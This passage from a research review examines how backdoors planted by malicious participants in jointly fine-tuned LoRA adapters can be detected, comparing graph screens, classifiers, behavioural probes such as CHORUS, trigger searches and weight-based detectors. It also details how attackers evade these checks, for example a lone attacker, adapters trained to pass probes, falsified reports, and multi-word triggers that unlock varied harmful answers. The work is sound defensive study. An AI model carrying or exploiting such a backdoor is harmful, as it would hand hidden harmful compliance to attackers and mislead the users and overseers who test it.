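- **Closeness**, 1/Σⱼ d(i, j), where d(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between i and j. It is high for a participant near the centre of the graph.

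Chen and colleagues publish the features for two example rounds. In both, the attackers' degree differs from that of the honest majority. The four attackers are linked only to one another, so each has a degree of 3. The six honest participants are all linked to one another in one round, so each has a degree of 5, and have no links in the other.

Betweenness is zero for all ten participants in both examples, so it could not have helped there. Yet removing it from the method hurt performance the most overall, lowering the true positive rate from 95.5% to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that attackers act as bridges between groups of honest participants, but their examples don't show this.

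FedGraph was also less reliable in some tests with four attackers. Refusal backdoors in Llama 2 still worked on 15% of prompts with the year trigger and 18% with the topic phrase, although the abstract reports success rates consistently below 10%. When the participants' data was most diverse, the true positive rate fell to 85% and the false positive rate rose to 5%. That test varied only the lengths of participants' texts, while real organisations' data would also differ in subject and style.

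### What happens with a single attacker

FedGraph's true positive rate fell to between 30% and 40% when Chen and colleagues reduced the number of attackers to one. The table again averages results across the five triggers. The last column is the share of rejected updates that were malicious, calculated from the two rates.

| Attackers among ten participants | True positive rate | False positive rate | Rejections that were correct |
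|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 24% |
| 2 | 85% | 7% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% | 82% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 96% |

The dip at three attackers comes mostly from the year trigger, where FedGraph rejected only 17% of malicious updates and the backdoor worked about as often as without a defence. The sharp fall from two attackers to one fits how the method works, since a lone attacker's update has no other malicious update to resemble.

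The example rounds show that a lone attacker stands out clearly in the graph only if the honest participants form a tight group and the attacker's update falls outside it. If honest updates are too diverse to be linked, every participant has a degree of 0, and the attacker's features are the same as everyone else's. If the attacker's update consists mostly of ordinary training, it may be similar enough to honest updates to join their group.

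A false positive rate of 11% sounds tolerable, but there are nine honest participants for every attacker. With a true positive rate of 30%, an average round has

- 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 correct rejections;
- 9 × 0.11 = 0.99 false rejections.

The screen therefore rejects about one honest participant's update in each round, and only 23% of its rejections (0.30/1.29) are correct. Rejecting participants at random would be correct 10% of the time, so the screen is better than chance. But a consortium that expelled a member after one rejection would usually expel an honest one.

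Counting rejections over many rounds could help identify the attacker. At these rates, the attacker would average 30 rejections in 100 rounds, compared with 11 for each honest participant. Ten rounds are too few, because even if false rejections were independent, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of the nine honest participants was rejected three or more times, matching the attacker's average. In practice, false rejections probably aren't independent. A children's hospital among general hospitals might be rejected repeatedly because its data is unusual, although the others may have joined to benefit from such data.

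The lone attacker's backdoor was weak even without a defence, succeeding 10% of the time on average. With FedGraph, it worked on at most about 1% of prompts for any trigger. Blocking a third of the malicious updates may therefore have been enough in this case, but the detection rates for a single attacker are consistent with a run of only ten rounds.

In a longer run, the backdoor could often succeed despite screening. In the toy model from earlier, with λ = 0.02 and the same conversion to success rates, a screen that blocked 35% of the attacker's updates would lower the success rate from 18% to 5% after ten rounds, but only from 93% to 76% after 50.

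Lone attackers may also do better in other settings. In a text-classification test, *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) gave each of three attackers among ten participants a different trigger, so none had an accomplice working on the same backdoor. By round ten, the triggers worked 33% of the time on average, although the model may have chosen the attacker's label by chance in some of these cases.

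### Other screens for adapters

A coordinator can avoid depending on similarities between attackers by learning in advance what a malicious update looks like. In Safe-FedLLM, which Tao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, the coordinator simulates honest and malicious training before the federation starts, then trains a classifier on the resulting updates. The classifier computes

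s = σ(a · x + c)

where x lists the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, a and c are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The coordinator gives less weight to participants whose updates look malicious.

Tao and colleagues tested Safe-FedLLM against attackers who trained a Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests. With three attackers among ten participants, the model answered 15% of harmful requests safely under plain averaging, 21% with Multi-Krum and 18% with FLAME. The strongest version of Safe-FedLLM raised the share to 77%, about the same as without an attacker.

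The experiments included two to five attackers but never one. The missing single-attacker test matters less than it would for FedGraph, because the classifier scores each update separately. The coordinator also picked only three participants per round, so with two attackers in the federation, about seven in eight of the rounds that included an attacker included exactly one.

A bigger problem is that these tests did not include a trigger. A participant planting a backdoor may train mostly on ordinary examples, so its updates could look quite different from those of someone training openly on harmful answers. To detect a backdoor, the classifier would probably need labelled examples of a similar attack.

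Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may need retraining for each base model and that it relies on participants' adapters starting from the same random values as the adapters used to train it. It also becomes less accurate as the shared model changes. Two versions therefore stop updating participants' scores after round 20, so they would not react if an intruder took over a participant later.

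The strongest version avoids this by having each participant train a second adapter used only for detection. But participants train this adapter on their own machines, so the coordinator has to trust that it reflects their real training.

Researchers disagree about which half of the adapter to examine. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the A matrices to detect poisoned updates, because the B matrices vary more with differences in honest participants' data. This should reduce false positives, but an attacker can make some progress toward planting a backdoor by changing only B. In federations that keep A fixed, this method would have no changes to examine.

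*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) screens updates using the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the model, rather than either matrix. It compares changes in these layers with a history of all participants' updates and estimates whether the current ones form one group or two. If it finds only one group, it rejects nobody, which should help avoid false positives when there is no attacker.

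In the main tests, up to 80 of the 200 participants were malicious, and they trained whole models on wrong target words without a hidden trigger. The tests are therefore weak evidence about a lone attacker with a backdoor. The method also wouldn't work with ordinary LoRA training, which leaves the normalisation layers unchanged.

### Can screening work with secure aggregation?

The coordinator can't screen updates by comparing or scoring them individually if secure aggregation gives it only their sum. It can still add noise to the sum. But a size limit has to apply to each update before summing, and a malicious participant could ignore the limit unless the protocol enforces it.

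A coordinator can compare updates without decrypting them. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites PEAR, which measures how similar the encrypted updates are and weights them accordingly. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) instead combines existing robust aggregation rules with computation on encoded data. These methods can keep updates private, but they don't make the comparison better at detecting a lone attacker.

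Another proposal, FedGT, uses group testing, which is better suited to finding a single attacker. The coordinator assigns participants to overlapping groups and sees only the sum of each group's updates. Four groups are enough for ten participants if each participant belongs to a different combination of groups. If only the first and third groups' sums look malicious, the attacker must be the participant who belongs to exactly those two groups.

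This works only if the coordinator can recognise a backdoor in a group's sum, where honest updates dilute it. Small or overlapping groups also reveal more about individual updates than a single total would.

In Dogani and colleagues' method, participants reveal the positions of their largest changes but not the values. Each participant sends a list Sᵢ of the K adapter weights that changed most, and the coordinator measures the overlap between two lists:

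overlap(i, j) = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / K

The coordinator then clusters the participants and rejects any minority cluster whose members have unusually similar lists. The remaining participants send their updates through secure aggregation. In a test with two attackers among ten participants, the backdoor's success rate stayed low with this screening and approached 100% without it. Accuracy on ordinary news classification fell from 69% to 65%, partly because rejecting the attackers also removed their clean data.

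The smallest share of attackers tested was two of 40 participants (5%). The screen classified 97.6% to 100% of participants correctly, but accepting everyone would have been right 95% of the time. A better measure is the chance that an attacker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest participant, which was at least 98%.

Neither measure covers a lone attacker. The screen averages the overlap between pairs of members in a cluster, and a cluster of one has no pairs. An extended version, meant for attackers with different triggers, rejects the cluster least similar to the majority if nothing else looks suspicious. That might catch a lone attacker, but it would also reject at least one participant in every round even if all of them were honest.

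Participants could also send false lists. When Dogani and colleagues tested this, detection accuracy fell as low as 71%, although the backdoors that were hardest to detect were also weaker. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let a participant show that its list matches its update without revealing the update. Their prototype took about four seconds to produce each proof, but it handled only 32 private inputs, whereas an adapter has millions of numbers. A valid proof also would not show that the participant had trained on clean data.

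## Can testing a model's behaviour reveal the backdoor?

Numerical screening checks only the weights in an update. Anyone who holds a complete adapter can also load it into the base model, ask questions and read the answers. This reveals little if the questions don't contain the trigger. Some newer tests work without the trigger, and one rejected every malicious adapter in a peer-to-peer network. But that test depends on the attacker always using the same refusal, as the attacker in that network did.

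### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An organisation usually tests a new model on benchmark questions and a set of harmful requests, neither of which is likely to contain the trigger. If a trigger turns up by chance in one of every million prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one odd refusal among 10,000 answers would be easy to miss.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of that of models fine-tuned without poisoned data. Without the trigger, most of the backdoored models behaved much like clean ones. The main exceptions were models with 8 and 12 billion weights that were backdoored to comply with unsafe requests. Even without the trigger, these answered up to 23% and 45% of harmful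 requests, respectively. A safety test would have flagged them, but only because they were generally less likely to refuse.

The poisoning did change scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores moved by up to 10 points, falling in models with a backdoor for unsafe compliance and rising in models with a backdoor for negative sentiment. To detect a backdoor this way, a consortium would need to compare its model with one trained on the same honest data without the attacker, which it can't train without knowing which participant to leave out.

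### Searching for the trigger

A defender could insert candidate triggers into prompts and watch for a change. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, 20 prompts per candidate and 1,000 answers per second, the search would take this long:

| Length of trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 32,000 | 11 minutes |
| Two tokens | About 1 billion | 237 days |
| Three tokens | About 33 trillion | About 20,800 years |

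A made-up word usually takes several tokens and a phrase takes more, so a blind search for the exact trigger is hopeless unless the trigger is a single token.

Searching for a trigger can work if it is a single token. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17. But they knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged, and a consortium might not know either. A high success rate was also weak evidence of a backdoor in some models. For example, 97% of random tokens made a model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe label harmful requests as safe.

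A defender may not need the whole trigger to activate a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time in the smallest model tested, though other models needed more of the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small classifier to react to a citation of one internet standard. It reacted to 96% of citations from the same series, but to only 17% of similar-looking citations from other series. A defender could therefore activate this backdoor with the wrong standard number, but would still have to guess the name of the series.

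Search methods that follow the model's gradients don't have to try every candidate trigger. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, these methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. In a post about this work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the defender has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Any language model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search for conditional behaviour in general would find all of them.

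If the trigger is a topic, there may be no particular token to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the kind of situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Zhou and colleagues also list triggers spread over several turns of a conversation, which a search using single prompts would miss.

### How CHORUS probes an adapter

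*ICLScan* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the real trigger. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another unusually easily from examples in its prompt. The defender invents a trigger, shows the model an example in which that trigger leads to the unwanted behaviour, and counts how often the model copies that behaviour.

Biswas and colleagues built this idea into CHORUS, a defence for peer-to-peer fine-tuning. Each node picks a random dictionary word, such as "Placid", and builds prompts from some of its own examples, which it keeps out of training. Each prompt contains two ordinary questions with their answers, a third question that includes "Placid" and is followed by a refusal, and a new question that also includes "Placid". The node tests each adapter it receives on 30 such prompts and marks the sender as suspect if more than 25% of the responses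 are refusals.

The attacker's average score ranged from 43% to 93% over 24 rounds, while the average for honest senders never exceeded about 10%. The choice of invented trigger word mattered little. Even with "the", the attacker's adapter refused 30% to 60% of the time in the first round, compared with at most 7% for a clean adapter. The probe therefore measures a general tendency to copy refusals and does not identify the real trigger.

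The probe becomes less effective as training continues. The attacker's average score peaked in round 3 and had halved by round 24, when some receivers scored it below the threshold. Biswas and colleagues suggest that once the adapter has firmly memorised the link between its own trigger and the refusal, an example in the prompt changes its behaviour less. CHORUS therefore adds another test for the memorised refusal itself.

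### Recovering the memorised reply

The node first has to find the refusal's wording. It uses the same kind of prompt but replaces the demonstrated refusal with a helpful answer. Nothing in the prompt now encourages refusal, so any refusal must come from the adapter's weights. The node generates answers with beam search, which follows the 16 most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one. In a separate comparison, beam search recovered the attacker's refusal from 52% of prompts, compared with 14% for random sampling.

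The node collects answers over ten rounds and looks for word sequences that keep recurring. It then measures how much a demonstration of each sequence y raises the probability that the adapter will produce it. Let

ℓ(y | x) = (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

be the average log-probability per token of y after prompt x, where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Biswas and colleagues define the movability of an adapter θ as

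Δ(θ, y) = average of [ℓ(y | prompt that demonstrates y) − ℓ(y | prompt that doesn't)]

An adapter that has never learned the sequence gives it a low probability, and a demonstration raises that probability a lot. An adapter trained to produce it already gives it a high probability, so the demonstration barely matters. The receiver compares the sender's adapter with its own:

r = Δ(θ_sender, y) / Δ(θ_receiver, y)

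It rejects the sender if r is below 0.1 for any of the sequences it tests.

For example, suppose the receiver's adapter gives each token of a refusal a typical probability of 0.2 without the demonstration and 0.6 with it. Its movability is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. If the demonstration raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.92 for the attacker's adapter, that adapter's movability is 0.02. The ratio of its movability to the receiver's is also 0.02, so the receiver rejects it. An honest sender's adapter that goes from 0.25 to 0.6 has a movability of 0.88 and a ratio of 0.8. In one measured case, the receivers' movability was 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, which gives a ratio of −0.07.

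Every chat model has memorised stock phrases such as "As an AI assistant", so even an honest sender's adapter barely moves on them. The receiver therefore leaves out any sequence on which its own adapter barely moves. For this to work, the receiver's adapter has to be fairly clean. If it has already learned the attacker's refusal, the receiver may discard the one sequence that would reveal the backdoor. Biswas and colleagues ran CHORUS from the first round, and a network that introduced it halfway through an attack might get much worse results.

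### How the receivers decide together

Each adapter goes to several neighbours, which pool their results. For the refusal probe, they exchange scores and reject the adapter if more than half the scores exceed the threshold. If three receivers measure 60%, 40% and 10%, all three reject the adapter, including the one whose probe missed the backdoor. A malicious receiver can report a false score, but this cannot change the result if honest scores on the same side of the threshold form a majority.

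For the movability test, the receivers share the sequences they recovered, and each tests all of them on its own machine. A malicious receiver can add useless sequences but cannot control the result. A node rejects an adapter for that round if either test flags it. A node stops using a neighbour's adapters after repeated rejections but checks that neighbour again every ten rounds, so an honest neighbour can return.

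### Results and comparison with AlignIns

Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS in the 16-node network described earlier, where, without a defence, the attacker made its neighbours refuse about half to two thirds of triggered prompts. They compared it with AlignIns, a numerical screen from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show the attack success rate at the attacker's neighbours.

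| Model and data | Malicious adapters rejected, CHORUS | Malicious adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Attack success, CHORUS | Attack success, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 100 | 75 | 0.1 | 37 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 100 | 92 | 2.6 | 34 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 100 | 97 | 2.8 | 35 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
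| Qwen3, Dolly | 100 | 96 | 4.7 | 36 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With CHORUS, refusals were about as rare as when the nodes knew who the attacker was and rejected all of its adapters and no others. No honest node refused more than 10% of triggered prompts in any round.

Each run had 1,008 decisions about honest adapters and 72 about malicious ones. In the worst of the four settings, CHORUS made about 47 false rejections and 72 correct ones per run. AlignIns did far worse, and with Llama 2 and Alpaca only about 13% of its rejections were correct.

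AlignIns compares the directions of the updates and the signs of their largest changes, then rejects any update whose score is more than one standard deviation from the median. At least one update nearly always is that far away, even when all of them are honest. Suppose three neighbours score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.84. The standard deviation is about 0.02, and the third score is 0.03 from the median, so AlignIns rejects that neighbour although all three are very similar. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlignIns was designed for a coordinator that sees all the updates, and a looser threshold might reject fewer honest ones. But in one check with the default threshold, AlignIns still rejected 48% of the honest updates in the first round when it was given all 16 nodes' updates.

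CHORUS made the total running time 3 to 4.1 times as long. The probe took 27% of the time and the movability test 73%. With Llama 2 and Alpaca, each test alone caught 90% to 92% of malicious adapters and kept the attack success rate at about 2%. A network with little computing power could therefore use only the probe against a simple attack, but it would lose the movability test's protection in later rounds.

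### Where CHORUS could fail

The perfect detection rate comes from 12 runs, each with one attacker, and the trigger word and refusal were the same in every run. Decisions within a run aren't independent, so the result is closer to 12 successes out of 12 than to hundreds of separate successes. That alone is compatible with detection failing in up to about 22% of such runs.

Biswas and colleagues also tested harder cases with Llama 2 and Alpaca, running each case once. With two or three attackers in the network, CHORUS still rejected every malicious adapter, but the attackers were spaced so that each honest node had only one malicious neighbour. Every neighbourhood therefore kept the honest majority that CHORUS requires. CHORUS also caught an attacker that averaged its neighbours' adapters into its own, as honest nodes do.

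Another attacker knew the words honest nodes used in the probe and trained its adapter to pass it. The nodes still stopped using its adapters by round 5. When they checked the attacker again in round 15, the probe no longer flagged it, but the movability test did. None of the attackers trained against the movability test, so it's unclear how well CHORUS would work against one that did.

Honest participants could cause false alarms that these experiments would not show, because the experiments used general instruction data, which gives little reason for one participant's adapter to memorise a stock reply. A hospital's training data, for example, might include many answers that end with the same sentence advising the patient to see a doctor. Its adapter would memorise that sentence and the other participants' adapters would not, which is the pattern the movability test detects. Similarly, a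 participant that trains on many safety refusals might copy refusals more readily in the probe.

CHORUS would probably do poorly against a backdoor for unsafe compliance, because the attacker's answers would differ from request to request, leaving no recurring sequence to recover. The probe would have to demonstrate a harmful answer and see whether the adapter copies it, but such demonstrations can also weaken the refusals of clean models. Similarly, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that scanners that look for consistent wording fail to detect backdoors that produce insecure code, because the same vulnerability can take many forms.

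### Testing a single finished model

*ICLScan* was designed for users who can only send prompts to a finished model, and its abstract reports nearly perfect detection. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 36 models that repeated a hostile sentence after a trigger, it caught only 13, even though the prompts demonstrated the exact sentence.

Timing may partly explain the difference from CHORUS. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until performance stopped improving, and Biswas and colleagues saw the probe weaken as the backdoor became established. If timing is the reason, a consortium should use this kind of probe from the first round instead of waiting for the finished model. The target behaviour may matter too, since a chat model can already refuse but has to learn to produce a hostile sentence.

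*ICLScan* also requires the defender to know which behaviour to demonstrate. It could in principle look for unsafe compliance, using a judge to decide which answers are harmful, but like CHORUS's probe, it has difficulty telling a backdoor from ordinary imitation.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It has four steps:

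1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the fragment when processing the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
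4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, so the method doesn't require a fixed reply. But its last step needs a way to score the unwanted behaviour. For insecure code, this was a program that finds vulnerabilities. For unsafe compliance, the defender would need harmful requests and a judge that can recognise harmful answers.

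The scanner depends even more on the first step. Biswas and colleagues found no trace of the trigger in text generated by the attacker's adapter or by an honest participant's adapter that had absorbed the backdoor. They then trained another adapter with a long trigger and many poisoned examples, which should have helped the scanner. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output.

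One possible reason is that each node in their network trains on its data only about once, so an adapter has little chance to memorise whole examples. An honest node that acquires the backdoor through averaging has never trained on a poisoned example. A participant's backdoor may therefore be harder to reconstruct than one trained directly into a single model.

Testing can also miss backdoors with broad triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

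### Looking for a backdoor in the adapter's weights

A defender can also examine an adapter without running it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, argue that a simple link from a trigger to a reply concentrates an adapter's change in a few directions. They measure this with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the weight change BA, which give its strength in each of its main directions:

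concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

The concentration is 0.8 if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. The detector combines concentration with four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A classifier learns to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones using these numbers. For each of three base models, the detector was calibrated on 500 labelled adapters and correctly classified all 100 new ones.

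The new backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a different attack. The results also depend on the base model. Lelle found a weight statistic that separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, a backdoored adapter had only a 65% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, compared with 50% for guessing.

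Lelle's behavioural test also worked on the larger model without adjustment. The test puts phrases in front of prompts and measures how often the classifier changes its answer. Detection was perfect when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger. When none did, the test caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters, with no false alarms.

Federated training also makes weight-based detection harder. Biswas and colleagues used correctly labelled adapters from their own network to train a detector designed by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It identified the attacker that ignored other participants' adapters, but in all 22 cases it missed the attacker that averaged them into its own. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to recognise the absence of averaging, not the backdoor. In a federation with a coordinator, every participant starts each round from the shared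 average, so a malicious adapter may look more like the one the detector missed.

Weight-based detection has one advantage for backdoors that cause unsafe compliance: it doesn't depend on how the reply is worded. But the consortium would need labelled adapters with this kind of backdoor, trained in a similar federation, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test backdoors of this kind.

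### What a consortium could check, and when

When participants join, they can agree on one base model and compare file hashes to confirm that everyone starts from the same weights. They should also scan any model files they receive for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code that runs when someone loads a file, which ordinary security software can look for, from behaviour hidden in the weights. The consortium can record how often the base model refuses harmless and harmful requests, as a baseline for later versions. It can also train clean and backdoored adapters on public data to calibrate a weight-based detector, if it wants to use one. These steps don't show what a participant will do after joining.

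The best time to test in each round is before averaging. In the toy model with ten participants and g = 0.5, the attacker's first upload contains half the full backdoor, while the shared model contains a twentieth after averaging. Using the earlier conversion to success rates, the trigger would work 50% of the time in the upload and 0.4% in the shared model. A coordinator that can open individual adapters could run the refusal probe on each one and combine the result with a numerical screen.

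Such a test would miss varied replies and any target behaviour that the consortium didn't think to demonstrate. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator could test only the average of the members' updates. Because false alarms are likely, a single rejection should exclude the update, not the member. The consortium should also keep earlier versions of the shared adapter so it can revert to one if a later test finds a problem.

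Before release, the consortium can repeat the harmful requests it used at admission, which would show whether the model has become less likely to refuse in general but would not reveal a backdoor. It can also test each token in the vocabulary as a trigger for each behaviour it is most worried about. With 20 prompts per token, this requires 640,000 answers per behaviour for Llama 2, and it would miss most triggers that are phrases. Participants can also test names and topics that matter to their own users, such as drugs, companies and public figures. This is the most direct check for a trigger that ordinary users would set off by accident, but it covers only the topics they list. A trigger reconstruction scan adds some protection if the model has memorised poisoned examples. If the consortium then trains the model further to weaken a possible backdoor, it should repeat these checks afterwards.

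A backdoor in which a secret phrase of several words unlocks varied harmful answers could get past all these checks. The usual test prompts don't contain the phrase, and the answers have no fixed wording to recover. The weight-based detector might catch it, but only if the calibration adapters resemble the attack. None of the detection studies here tests this kind of backdoor in an adapter that several participants trained together.
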